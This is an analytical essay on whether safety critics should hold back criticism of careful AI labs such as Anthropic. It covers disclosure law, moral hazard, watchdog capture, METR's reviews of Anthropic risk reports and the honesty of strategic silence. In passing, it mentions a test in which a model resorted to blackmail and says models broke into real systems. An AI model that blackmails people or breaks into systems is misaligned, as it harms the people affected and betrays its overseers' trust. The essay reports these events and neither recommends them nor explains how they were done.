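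The fines alone are unlikely to worry any lab. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A finding that a lab broke the law would be much more damaging, because customers, investors and critics could cite it.

The law also leaves large gaps. Deceptive behaviour by a model counts as a critical incident only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it, so a lab would not have to report something like the blackmail experiment as an incident. A break-in that injured nobody might not count either. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security if published. A lab could therefore obey the law and still publish much less than Anthropic did about Opus 4.

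Badly designed disclosure rules can encourage companies to say less. In a radio interview published by Knowledge at Wharton, the accounting professor Mirko Heinle pointed out that a proposed American rule would have required companies to report supply-chain emissions only if those emissions mattered to their targets, so a company with no target might have nothing to report. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it penalizes developers for breaking their own published frameworks but lets them decide what to promise. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Other labs could respond to such accusations by writing vaguer frameworks.

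Confidential reporting avoids some of these problems. California's emergency services office receives the incident reports privately and will publish only anonymous summaries, so a lab can tell the state about a frightening failure without attracting bad press. But the public then has to trust officials to act on the reports.

Private reports could also provide the evidence this debate lacks. An auditor could compare what labs tell the government with what they publish in their system cards. If the gap widened after a wave of criticism, and widened most for the kind of finding critics had attacked, that would be the first direct sign of labs hiding dangers to avoid blame.

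## What happens if careful labs are spared

If critics left the careful labs alone, those labs would lose no customers to bad publicity and would have one less reason to hide alarming results. But their incentive to be careful would also weaken, which is the kind of problem economists call moral hazard.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is when people take more risk, or fewer precautions, because somebody else will bear some of the loss if things go wrong. Insurance is the usual example. Suppose a cyclist's $1,000 bicycle has a 10% chance of being stolen each year. A good lock would reduce the chance to 5%, but she would pay $30 a year to avoid the bother of using it. Without insurance, the lock saves her $50 a year on average, so she uses it. If an insurer promises to replace the bicycle, a theft costs her nothing, so she stops locking it, and the insurer can't check every time she parks.

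Insurers reduce the problem by making customers pay the first part of any loss, called the excess or deductible. If the cyclist has to pay the first $400, using the lock saves her only $20 a year, so she still doesn't bother. If she has to pay the first $800, it saves her $40 and she starts using it again. She changes her behaviour once the excess passes $600.

The parts of this example correspond to labs and their critics as follows:

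| Insurance | AI labs |
|---|---|
| The cyclist | A careful lab |
| The lock | A costly precaution, such as holding back a model for more tests |
| The theft | News that the lab skipped a precaution or broke a promise |
| The price of a new bicycle | The customers, staff and influence that bad publicity would cost the lab |
| The insurer | Critics who agree to withhold blame |
| The excess | Whatever blame they give anyway |

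Critics who spare a lab, unlike insurers, charge it no premium and don't cover the losses when something goes wrong. The public bears most of the risk from a dangerous model, and bad publicity is one of the few penalties a lab faces for imposing that risk.

The comparison with insurance exaggerates the problem for the worst dangers. A fully insured cyclist needn't care about theft, but the head of an AI company would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Sparing a lab from criticism should do little to weaken its precautions against extinction, if its leaders think extinction is a serious possibility. It is more likely to weaken promises that no outsider can enforce and precautions that mostly protect other people.

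Sparing careful-sounding labs from criticism would reward safetywashing, because the labs with the most to hide would gain the most by talking about safety. Insurers find a similar pattern, in which people who expect a loss are the keenest to buy cover.

### The lowest standard that keeps the exemption

If critics spare the most careful lab, it only has to stay ahead of the second most careful to avoid criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, so Anthropic could have lost 0.37 points and still come first. If critics instead spared every lab that scored above xAI's 0.65, Anthropic could have lost two points, or two full letter grades, and still been spared.

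Anthropic shows no sign of aiming for the lowest score that would keep it in first place. Its lead over OpenAI was about the same in July as in December. But critics were attacking it on forums throughout that period, so its record doesn't show how it would behave if they stopped. The escape clause in its scaling policy is less reassuring, because a lab with such a clause already judges its duties partly by comparison with a worse lab.

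This objection leaves out the lab in second place. If critics spared only the best lab, OpenAI could win the exemption by raising its score by 0.39 points, and Anthropic would need to stay well ahead to keep it. Two labs that both wanted the exemption might push each other's standards up. This would work only if critics started criticizing Anthropic as soon as it fell behind, and if OpenAI cared about their approval. OpenAI may not care very much if its customers rarely consider safety ratings.

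### Someone is always worse

If critics spared every AI company that had a worse rival, they would have almost nobody left to criticize. Eight of the nine companies in the index can point to another with a lower score. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, OpenAI can point to Google DeepMind, and even xAI can point to DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral has the lowest score, but it could probably find a worse company outside the index.

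But the argument for sparing careful labs works only if the criticized lab's customers would move to a less careful rival, and this becomes less likely further down the safety ranking. By a rough estimate, about 81 of every 100 businesses that left OpenAI for Anthropic, SpaceXAI or Google would go to Anthropic, which has a better safety rating than OpenAI. This uses Ramp's figures for how many businesses pay each rival, and the same method as the earlier estimate that 79 of every 100 businesses leaving Anthropic would go to OpenAI. OpenAI can truthfully say that xAI is worse, but criticizing OpenAI would mostly help a more careful lab.

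So the excuse has a logical limit, but a company that uses it in public has no reason to say so. People can also easily use it against laws that would cover every American lab. In August 2026 David Sacks dismissed the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving licence offices, which are notorious for queues. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that it would put the United States at a disadvantage to China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". The most careful American lab could make the same complaint about any rule that China didn't adopt.

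Elmore thinks Anthropic also uses its good reputation to excuse conduct it finds alarming in others. For example, she says Amodei holds deals for money from Middle Eastern dictators against OpenAI but considers them acceptable for Anthropic when it needs the money, because Anthropic is the good company. If critics accepted this reasoning, a lab could use its record of care to justify almost anything that helped it compete.

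### A good name that protects the whole industry

Elmore's main objection to sparing Anthropic is about regulation. She calls it possibly "the most insidious AI company", because she thinks it does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by making the attempt look responsible. According to her, Anthropic has popularized the idea that superintelligence is safe if Anthropic builds it. People who believe this think they can have the power without the danger, and they hesitate to oppose an industry that seems to contain at least one good company. The less careful companies therefore benefit from Anthropic's reputation.

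Elmore makes a similar point about recruitment. Anthropic argues that researchers must build powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Elmore says idealistic young people who had wanted to make AI safer treated this argument as permission to take jobs making it more capable. Other labs then used the same reasoning to justify their own work. If she is right, criticism that made such people less comfortable at Anthropic might slow the whole field, even if a few of them went to OpenAI.

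Elmore offers no polls or votes to support her claim about regulation, and recent events don't fit it very well. By October 2026, after models had broken into real systems and lab employees had warned of disaster, Hashim expected stronger state laws soon and thought the federal bills should be stronger too. Anthropic's top safety ranking hadn't prevented this change in mood. The change might have come sooner without Anthropic, but officials who oppose regulation, such as Sacks, accuse the company of scaring people rather than citing it as proof that the industry can be trusted.

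A careful lab can also make regulation easier to pass. When one company already tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results, its competitors can't easily claim that a law requiring this is impossible to obey. Lawmakers in California and New York drew on safety frameworks that labs had written voluntarily.

The leaked draft bill supports a narrower version of Elmore's worry. If members of Congress think of Anthropic as the safety company, they may assume its proposal is about as strict as anyone concerned with safety could want. Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer its draft as a "template or anchor". Advocates who had agreed to spare Anthropic could not have objected as the draft circulated. Instead, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after days of criticism, the company told lawmakers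 it would rewrite part of the bill. This is a strong reason not to give any lab a general exemption from criticism, even for someone who thinks Elmore is wrong about everything else.

### Watchdogs who depend on the lab

A lab can also escape criticism because the people who ought to criticize it need something from it. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, alleged that watchdogs who depend on a lab for money, jobs or goodwill stop watching it. He named no groups and gave no examples, so nobody can check the charge directly. Anthropic's supporters can also point to his ties to xAI.

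The conditions for this kind of capture exist. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of Anthropic's first investors, have also been among the biggest donors to AI safety work. Many safety researchers have friends at Anthropic or might like to work there. Its new public benefit fund could add to the problem. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic's stock was worth about $75 billion, and giving away 2% of that each year would mean $1.5 billion in grants. Groups that monitor AI companies would have a good reason to be polite if they received some of that money or hoped to. Even if nobody told them to keep quiet, they could choose to investigate other companies instead.

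Still, some people with such ties criticize Anthropic. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first, yet the institute's chair and president both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, relies on labs for access to them. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Even if that conclusion was too generous, METR's doubts about the methods suggest that it was still scrutinizing Anthropic's work.

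A researcher could test the allegation by listing every group that works on AI policy and recording what each one said in the week after the draft bill leaked. If groups with money or recent hires from Anthropic were much quieter than similar groups without them, Hendrycks would have some evidence. But some groups may keep quiet because they honestly believe that criticism helps xAI, and outsiders can't distinguish them from groups that are afraid of losing a grant. A captured watchdog could therefore use the argument for sparing careful labs as a respectable explanation for its silence.

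Capture would matter even more if the law relied on evaluators that labs choose and pay, as Anthropic's draft did. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. If the evaluator went easy on the lab to keep the contract, officials might not learn about a dangerous model until it was too late to stop it.

### Blame in proportion

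These objections are strongest against sparing careful labs completely. Critics can also blame a lab less when it behaves better but still blame it somewhat, much as an insurer makes customers bear part of a loss. The lab's incentives depend on how much the blame changes with its conduct.

Suppose a lab could reduce the harm it does from 75 points to 70. If critics never attack it, or always attack it as hard as they can, they treat it the same whether or not it improves, so it gains nothing from them by improving. If they instead criticize it in proportion to the harm, so that it loses one point of goodwill for each point of harm, it loses 5 fewer points by improving.

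Elmore wants to "draw clear bright lines" between people who favour a pause and people building superintelligence. A lab can satisfy her only by stopping, so her criticism gives it no reason to make smaller improvements. She would probably accept that, since she thinks smaller improvements mainly help labs look respectable. This lack of incentive is a serious problem for reformers, who believe that better tests and safeguards reduce the danger.

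Anthropic's defenders can also complain that the reformers discourage other labs from being careful. A rival's executives might see Anthropic lose a Pentagon contract over its principles, then see safety advocates single it out for attack, and decide that a company gains nothing by being careful. This is a reasonable worry if critics treat Anthropic more harshly than a worse lab. Suppose they make Anthropic lose 60 points of goodwill for breaking a promise, while xAI loses only 20 because it never promised anything. Every lab would then do better by promising less. Critics could restore the reward for being careful by going easier on Anthropic, but being much harder on xAI would also restore it, without the moral hazard of sparing careful labs.

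If critics spare a lab, customers can still discipline it by leaving, rivals by advertising its failures, and employees by objecting or resigning. But businesses leave over price, quality and data rules far more readily than over catastrophic risk. Rivals are a little more help. For example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Employees probably have the most influence, since Anthropic recruited many of its staff by promising to be careful. But sparing the lab would weaken their influence, because they often learn from outside critics how their company compares with its promises, and they find it easier to raise a concern that people outside are already discussing.

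### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, who is general counsel at the AI policy advocacy group Encode. By this argument, Calvin should have held back. He wrote his list of nine charges in response to how Anthropic had handled criticism of its leaked bill. Mowshowitz summarizes Calvin's question as "what even is Anthropic?"

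| Calvin's charges | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, lets Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business and began before he called on the industry to slow down |
| It dropped its commitment to pause, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
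| It sent Congress a misleading letter about its models' break-ins, remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and said he believed the comments came from "a constructive, honest place". He thought strong defences against corporate power were healthy in a free society, and especially important when the stakes are this high. He also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

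He disagreed with most of the substance and wrote that a good fraction of the charges followed from Anthropic's long-standing strategy, the race to the top. He thought the sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Mowshowitz understands him to mean that even the lapses he admitted don't prove the company performs badly, because the right number of errors isn't zero.

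The three charges Amodei conceded were about a letter, a remark and a draft, all of which Anthropic could withdraw or rewrite without slowing down. The six he defended concern how fast the company builds AI and which rules bind it. This suggests that criticism can change what Anthropic writes more easily than its strategy. It doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because someone who believed in the race to the top would divide the charges the same way.

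### What Amodei's welcome is worth

The argument for sparing careful labs treats Anthropic as the victim of criticism, but Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejects its conclusion. He knows better than any outsider how many customers and recruits the company has lost. If criticism were doing serious damage, he would have a strong motive to ask his allies to stop. Instead, he told one of them that the scrutiny benefits the public.

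But this was also easy to write, because welcoming criticism makes a chief executive look confident and commits him to nothing. Asking for less would make him look weak and would seem to confirm that the company had something to hide. He might therefore have written much the same thing even if the criticism was hurting Anthropic. Suppose there was a 90% chance he would write it if criticism did the company little harm and an 80% chance if it did a lot. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance of little harm only from 50% to about 53%.

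He is also more selective about criticism than his reply to Calvin suggests. In an August post quoted by Fortune, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He told his critics that this was "the criticism you should be making", rather than complaints about messaging and marketing. A company can answer that criticism by building more AI, which Anthropic already wanted to do.

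Specific admissions are riskier than a general welcome for criticism. In a long post on 7 December replying to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, Amodei admitted that he had never read the leaked bill. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that the post quickly drew nearly 1.9 million views and many attacks. Many came from people who thought a private company's chief executive had no business designing American law, and some accused him of trying to crush open-weight models. His candid answer to a safety advocate had given his other opponents a new way to attack him. That makes the admission better evidence of sincerity, but it also gives supporters of the argument a small example of how a dispute among people who fear AI can hurt a careful lab.

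Even if Amodei is sincere, he may be wrong about the effects. He can see what criticism does to Anthropic but not how it influences decisions at xAI or DeepSeek. He also has no special authority to decide who deserves blame, since the public bears the risk too.

### Better conduct or better press releases

Bullock had complained that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI laws, and that people should now judge the company by what it does. Research on boycotts gives his complaint some support. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded American companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's "prosocial claims", meaning press releases about its good works, such as charity, environmental programmes or disaster relief, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after it.

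The average for boycotted companies rose from 2.42 claims before the boycott to 3.37 after it. McDonnell and King matched each of them with a company that activists had not boycotted and that was similar in size, reputation and number of past claims. The average for these matched companies fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4. Adjusted for the companies' total number of press releases, the results imply that a boycott raised the number of claims by about 58%.

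None of the releases that followed a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King conclude that the companies were trying to dilute the bad publicity without drawing attention to the complaint. Companies made about 12% more claims for each extra newspaper article. Those in the top third of Fortune's reputation ranking made claims at a 30% higher rate than those in the middle third.

A Georgetown University summary of this research says companies with excellent reputations raised their charitable giving by up to 30%, but in the published paper that figure refers to press releases. After a boycott, the typical release was no more likely to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. Total giving might still have risen, because there were more releases. Even careful readers can easily mistake announcements for actions. McDonnell and King called the same releases "social actions" in an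 earlier draft.

One result looks a little like moral hazard. Among the companies that had publicized the most good works before a boycott, those with the highest reputations were the least likely to respond with many new claims of good works. After ten earlier claims, a highly ranked company had a little over a 50% chance of making at least four more, compared with nearly 70% for an unranked one. McDonnell and King suggest that executives at the highly ranked companies felt "insured" against reputational damage. If so, a company with a very good name and plenty of good publicity may pay less attention to its critics' attacks. But the study measured only publicity, so it would have missed any other response, and these companies may also have had nothing more to publicize.

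Boycotts can change a company's conduct as well as produce publicity. McDonnell and King describe a campaign against Heinz, whose StarKist tuna came from fishing fleets that killed dolphins. The campaign's director wanted people to associate Heinz with slaughtered dolphins when it was trying to look healthy and caring. He didn't claim that the campaign would have much effect on the company's revenue. In 1990, Heinz protected its image by agreeing to stop buying tuna from boats that caught dolphins in their nets. Customers could check the promise because the whole industry faced the same scrutiny.

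Amodei's reply to Calvin resembles the press releases in that it answered complaints about speed and broken commitments partly with a list of unrelated good works. But several of those works, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China, were expensive. Amodei also addressed the complaints themselves, which none of the companies in the study did in their releases.

Anthropic's later response included changes to its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced the training delay and said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait partly addresses Calvin's complaint about using AI to speed up AI research, a practice Amodei had called ordinary business a month earlier. But two weeks is a short time, critics may not have caused the change, and the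 wait is hard to verify. Outsiders would notice if a model came out late, but only Anthropic's staff, or an evaluator working inside the company, could tell whether somebody had used it for research before the 14 days were up.

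## How the answer depends on the kind of criticism

Two different kinds of criticism of Anthropic appeared in November 2026. On the 5th, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. On the 19th, demonstrators outside the Nasdaq exchange chanted "This IPO has got to go!" (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). Anthropic can recheck the threshold and carry on with its work, but it can't satisfy the demonstrators without giving up its share sale.

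The kind of criticism makes no difference to premise 1, that labs differ in care and it matters who leads. It does affect the other four premises:

| Kind of criticism | Premise it weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rather than general | 5: criticism does too little good | The lab knows what to fix |
| Comparative rather than about one lab | 3 and 4: careful labs suffer most, and reckless ones gain | Worse labs take blame too, and customers learn which ones to avoid |
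| Private first rather than public at once | 2: criticism costs the lab something | Customers and recruits don't hear about a problem the lab fixes quickly |
| About conduct rather than the company's existence | 5 | The lab can comply and stay in business |
| Accurate rather than careless | 5 | The lab fixes a real problem instead of rebutting a false one |

Careless criticism, by contrast, strengthens the same premise. It also makes later criticism less effective, because a lab that has rebutted several false charges can more easily dismiss a true one.

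Many criticisms combine different kinds. *The MisAnthropic Statement* went public at once and condemned one company, Anthropic. Its verdict that Anthropic isn't safe is general, but anyone can check its charge that the company weakened its safety pledges.

A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows why the difference between specific and general criticism matters. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long post there called Anthropic untrustworthy and argued, among other things, that the company had no clear way of deciding when to stop building larger models. One commenter objected that a good critique names a standard of behaviour and compares organizations with it. "Untrustworthy" could mean less honest than OpenAI, companies in general or an ordinary person, and each claim needs different evidence.

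The post's author replied that a blunt conclusion is sometimes the accurate one. Others thought the standard was already clear, since Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them. The commenter conceded that demanding more care makes criticism more work to produce. That is a real burden, because most critics are unpaid and the company has a communications department. But when critics name a standard, Anthropic can try to meet it, and readers can apply it to OpenAI as well.

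### A true flaw in the careful lab's testing

Some criticism points out a serious but fixable flaw in how a careful lab tests its models. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in the spring of 2026 came close to this. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the model had become too capable for most of the company's automated tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

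The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Five of the 16 participants initially gave some other answer, and Anthropic asked those five what they had meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

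METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and final versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May. By then it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it released both its original review and an updated one without that complaint, which let readers see the mistake and the promised correction. METR (2026) still judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only on the basis of its own tests and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research in months of public use.

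The argument for holding back is very weak here. The flaw was real, the lab could fix it, and few customers would cancel a subscription over the wording of a staff survey. It is less clear whether the researcher should go to the lab before going public. We can compare the options using the earlier harm formula. Suppose a fix makes the lab 1% safer, and publicity drives one of its 30 units of activity to rivals. Suppose also, with invented odds, that the lab fixes half the flaws it hears about privately and 90% of those that become public, including 80% of the ones it ignored when told privately.

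| Approach | Expected change in harm |
|---|---|
| Tell the lab and never publish | −11.3 |
| Publish at once | −5.8 |
| Tell the lab, then publish if it does nothing | −13.1 |

Going to the lab first does best because it avoids publicity in half the cases and keeps the threat of publicity in the rest. But the flaw stays in place while the two sides talk, and other labs with the same flaw don't hear about it. Critics could inform those labs by publishing even after the first lab has fixed the flaw, as METR did. A deadline for the fix would limit the delay. Software security researchers often give companies 90 days before they disclose a vulnerability.

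Private access also gives the lab some control over its critic. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review, though it allowed publication and redacted nothing. In October the company began giving a METR team more access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish its results.

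In the first big assessment after that, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is another form of the fear behind premise 4. It may be a good reason, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be useful to xAI. But outsiders can't check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR had at least kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

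### A demand that one lab close

Suppose a campaigner demands that the careful lab close while its rivals continue. In the earlier example, if all 30 of the lab's units moved to rivals, three-quarters of them to middling labs, harm would rise by about 410 points. Some might disappear instead, for example if researchers left the field, but customers could easily switch to OpenAI, and other labs would readily take Anthropic's computing power.

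The lab is also very unlikely to agree, so the demand could drive away customers and recruits without making the lab any safer. The argument for holding back is stronger here than in the other three cases.

Campaigners can avoid most of this problem by asking for something that covers every lab. Some of the Nasdaq demonstrators' signs read "Freeze AI", which would stop OpenAI and Google too, but their chant was only about Anthropic's share sale. Several of the groups were climate or socialist organizations with complaints that went well beyond AI safety. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reported that around a hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices the same day to denounce its race toward more powerful models. A protest outside one company's offices can still support a general halt if the protesters make clear that they want one.

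Some campaigners would reject the arithmetic. In another LessWrong discussion, a critic of Anthropic argued that most people think it is wrong to risk everyone's life and wouldn't excuse a company because its share of the risk was small. Another participant thought it made little sense to debate whether Anthropic should exist while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still operating. The critic's moral claim could be right even if closing Anthropic alone would make the world more dangerous. But it applies at least as strongly to the other labs, so it doesn't explain why a campaigner would ask only Anthropic to close.

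### One standard that every lab fails

A reviewer who applies one published standard to every lab might find that the careful lab scores best but still fails. The Future of Life Institute's safety index is close to an example of this, although it has no official pass mark. If the pass mark were a B, or 3.0 points, Anthropic would have missed it by 0.34 points in July, OpenAI by 0.72 and xAI by 2.35.

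Premises 3 and 4 are weaker because the review criticizes the worst labs most. A customer who gives up on Anthropic after reading it has also been warned about xAI, and OpenAI can hardly use the result in its advertising. Premise 5 is weaker too, because every lab can see where it lost marks.

The main danger of ranking labs is that readers will overlook that even the top lab failed. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus agrees that OpenAI and xAI are more irresponsible than Anthropic but objects to judging Anthropic against the average lab. Brangus argues that if four companies were building portals to let superior beings into our world, nobody should be reassured that one seemed more reasonable than the rest. A reviewer can guard against this misreading by reporting how far each lab is from passing before saying which came first.

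A poorly chosen standard can also bring back the bias it was meant to remove. If the test is whether a lab kept its promises, a company that promised nothing can't fail. A test of whether each lab published a safety report with its latest model applies equally to all of them. A reviewer should choose the standard before looking at the results, since choosing the right questions can make almost any lab look best or worst.

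### A critic only the careful lab listens to

Some critics can influence only one lab. In 2024, a safety advocate who considered Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety wrote it a list of nearly 20 requests, including better security, clearer rules for testing, and audits by outside groups. The advocate chose Anthropic because it was the most likely to listen, and said a list for any other lab would contain most of the same requests and many more. An Anthropic employee received nearly all of the list two weeks before the advocate posted it on LessWrong.

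The employee's public reply was polite but mostly unfavourable. He wrote that many requests were impractical, and that telling a company to do more of something is little use without a reason to think its current balance is wrong. He asked who would count as an auditor, how auditors would keep their access secure and who would decide what they could publish. He described the people around AI safety as by far the most hostile environment he spent time in, and said he could see why many colleagues avoided writing in public.

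Within three days of posting the list, the advocate decided that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention. The advocate later marked one request, a programme for reporting flaws in Anthropic's models, as done. Two years on, METR had the kind of access that the employee had found hard to arrange, so that request was evidently possible to meet. The list may have had nothing to do with it, since Anthropic attributes the access to its own September commitment and to the White House accord it signed that month.

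Premise 3 is true almost by definition for a critic like this, who criticizes only the careful lab. But the careful lab is also where the criticism does good. If criticizing xAI would have no effect, sparing Anthropic would only save it the customers it would have lost, and private requests lose it hardly any. The critic should therefore do as the advocate did and try private requests first, then say plainly in any published criticism that other labs are worse.

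Such a critic can also ask the lab to do things that would affect other labs. For example, Anthropic can't make xAI test its models, but it can support a law that would. Critics should also occasionally check whether the other labs really ignore them, since even xAI published its missing safety documents after researchers complained.

### Hiding the labels

It is hard to judge a company's conduct without being influenced by its name. To test how much the name matters, critics could read that a lab said it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, and later took the commitment back. This description fits both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The critics would rate how much blame the lab deserves, from 0 to 10, before learning which lab it is.

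If a critic gives the unnamed lab 5, then raises the score to 8 for Anthropic and lowers it to 4 for Google, something besides the conduct is affecting the judgement. The critic may have a good reason, for example that Anthropic used its promise to recruit staff and Google didn't. The organizer can add that fact to the description, hide the name again and have the critic score it again. If the gap closes, the critic was responding to the fact; otherwise, it was probably the name. The same test would catch a defender of Anthropic who excuses its models' break-ins as accidents but calls Meta's reckless.

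A proper experiment would randomly split critics into two groups and give both the same description, with Anthropic's name on it for one group and xAI's for the other. The difference between the groups' average scores would measure the effect of the name. Nobody seems to have tried this with critics of AI labs. It would work badly for famous episodes because critics would recognize the lab involved. For example, only one lab has fought the Pentagon over limits on military use.

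Ignoring a lab's name discards information, but that can be sensible when somebody wants to exploit that information. *Paranoia*, an essay on coping with people who try to manipulate what others believe, describes strategies of "making yourself dumber" to be harder to exploit. A lab that has spent years building a reputation for safety would like critics to give it the benefit of the doubt, which they can't do if they don't know which lab they are judging.

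The test shows whether conduct deserves criticism, but not what will happen if somebody publishes the criticism. Who gains from a lab's losses depends on which lab it is, so premise 4 has to be assessed with the names restored. A supporter of holding back could pass the test by blaming Anthropic and xAI equally for the same act, and still want critics to publish only the complaint about xAI. That person would be asking critics to keep quiet about something they believe to be true and important.

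### Honesty and the critic's credibility

A critic can mislead people without lying. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates this with a person who flips a coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How much the report proves depends on how the person chose which flips to report.

Suppose a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and listeners have no idea which side. It is flipped ten times, and a reporter truthfully tells them that three particular flips landed heads. This report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose those flips. If the reporter picked them in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

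Critics who spare Anthropic are leaving out some of the unfavorable evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious flaw, and a critic who looks would find it 80% of the time. If the critic publishes whatever turns up, readers who see no criticism can lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 17%. If the critic would have kept quiet anyway, the estimate should stay at 50%, but readers who don't know that the critic withholds findings will still lower it to 17%.

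People do read silence as approval. According to Brangus, well-respected friends complain that others assume they are big fans of anyone in AI safety they don't criticize. Many people in the field have also told Brangus that they consciously criticize labs less in public to keep good relations with them. They usually do this for access to models or future cooperation, rather than for fear of helping xAI, but their silence misleads readers in the same way.

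A critic could avoid misleading readers by announcing the policy of silence. METR does something like this when it tells readers that Anthropic has redacted evidence. But if a critic announced that they don't publish criticism of Anthropic because it might help xAI, their silence would protect Anthropic much less, since readers would stop treating it as approval and might suspect the worst. Strategic silence works best when the audience doesn't know about it, which is a good reason to distrust it. Strategic silence would also hurt Anthropic in the long run, because readers would have little reason to trust a favourable review from a critic who would never publish a bad one.

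The damage to credibility belongs in the calculation, and it can be large enough to change the result. In the earlier example, harm rises by 13.75 points when criticism drives one unit to rivals and changes nothing at the lab. Suppose a critic avoids this by keeping quiet. Suppose also that the critic's other work prevents 60 points of harm a year, and that there is a 30% chance of the silence coming to light and halving the critic's influence for two years. The expected cost is

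$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 60 \times 2 = 18$$

If the chance of discovery were 10%, the expected loss would be only 6, and keeping quiet would look worthwhile. But critics who make this estimate have a reason to choose a low probability, and they wouldn't bear all of the harm. If leaked messages showed that several safety groups had agreed to go easy on Anthropic, David Sacks and others who accuse the company of exaggerating danger for profit would have their best evidence yet. Advocates who had never joined the agreement would lose credibility too.

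For people who consider honesty a duty, showing that silence would do more good than harm isn't enough to justify it. But the duty doesn't require critics to publish everything they know. A critic who discovers how to get past a lab's protections against biological weapons should report that the protections failed and keep the method private. Critics also don't have to study every lab. A critic can decide in advance to examine only xAI, say so, and publish whatever turns up, just as the coin's reporter could choose three flips before seeing how they landed. But it is dishonest to examine Anthropic, find a serious problem, and let people go on believing there wasn't one.
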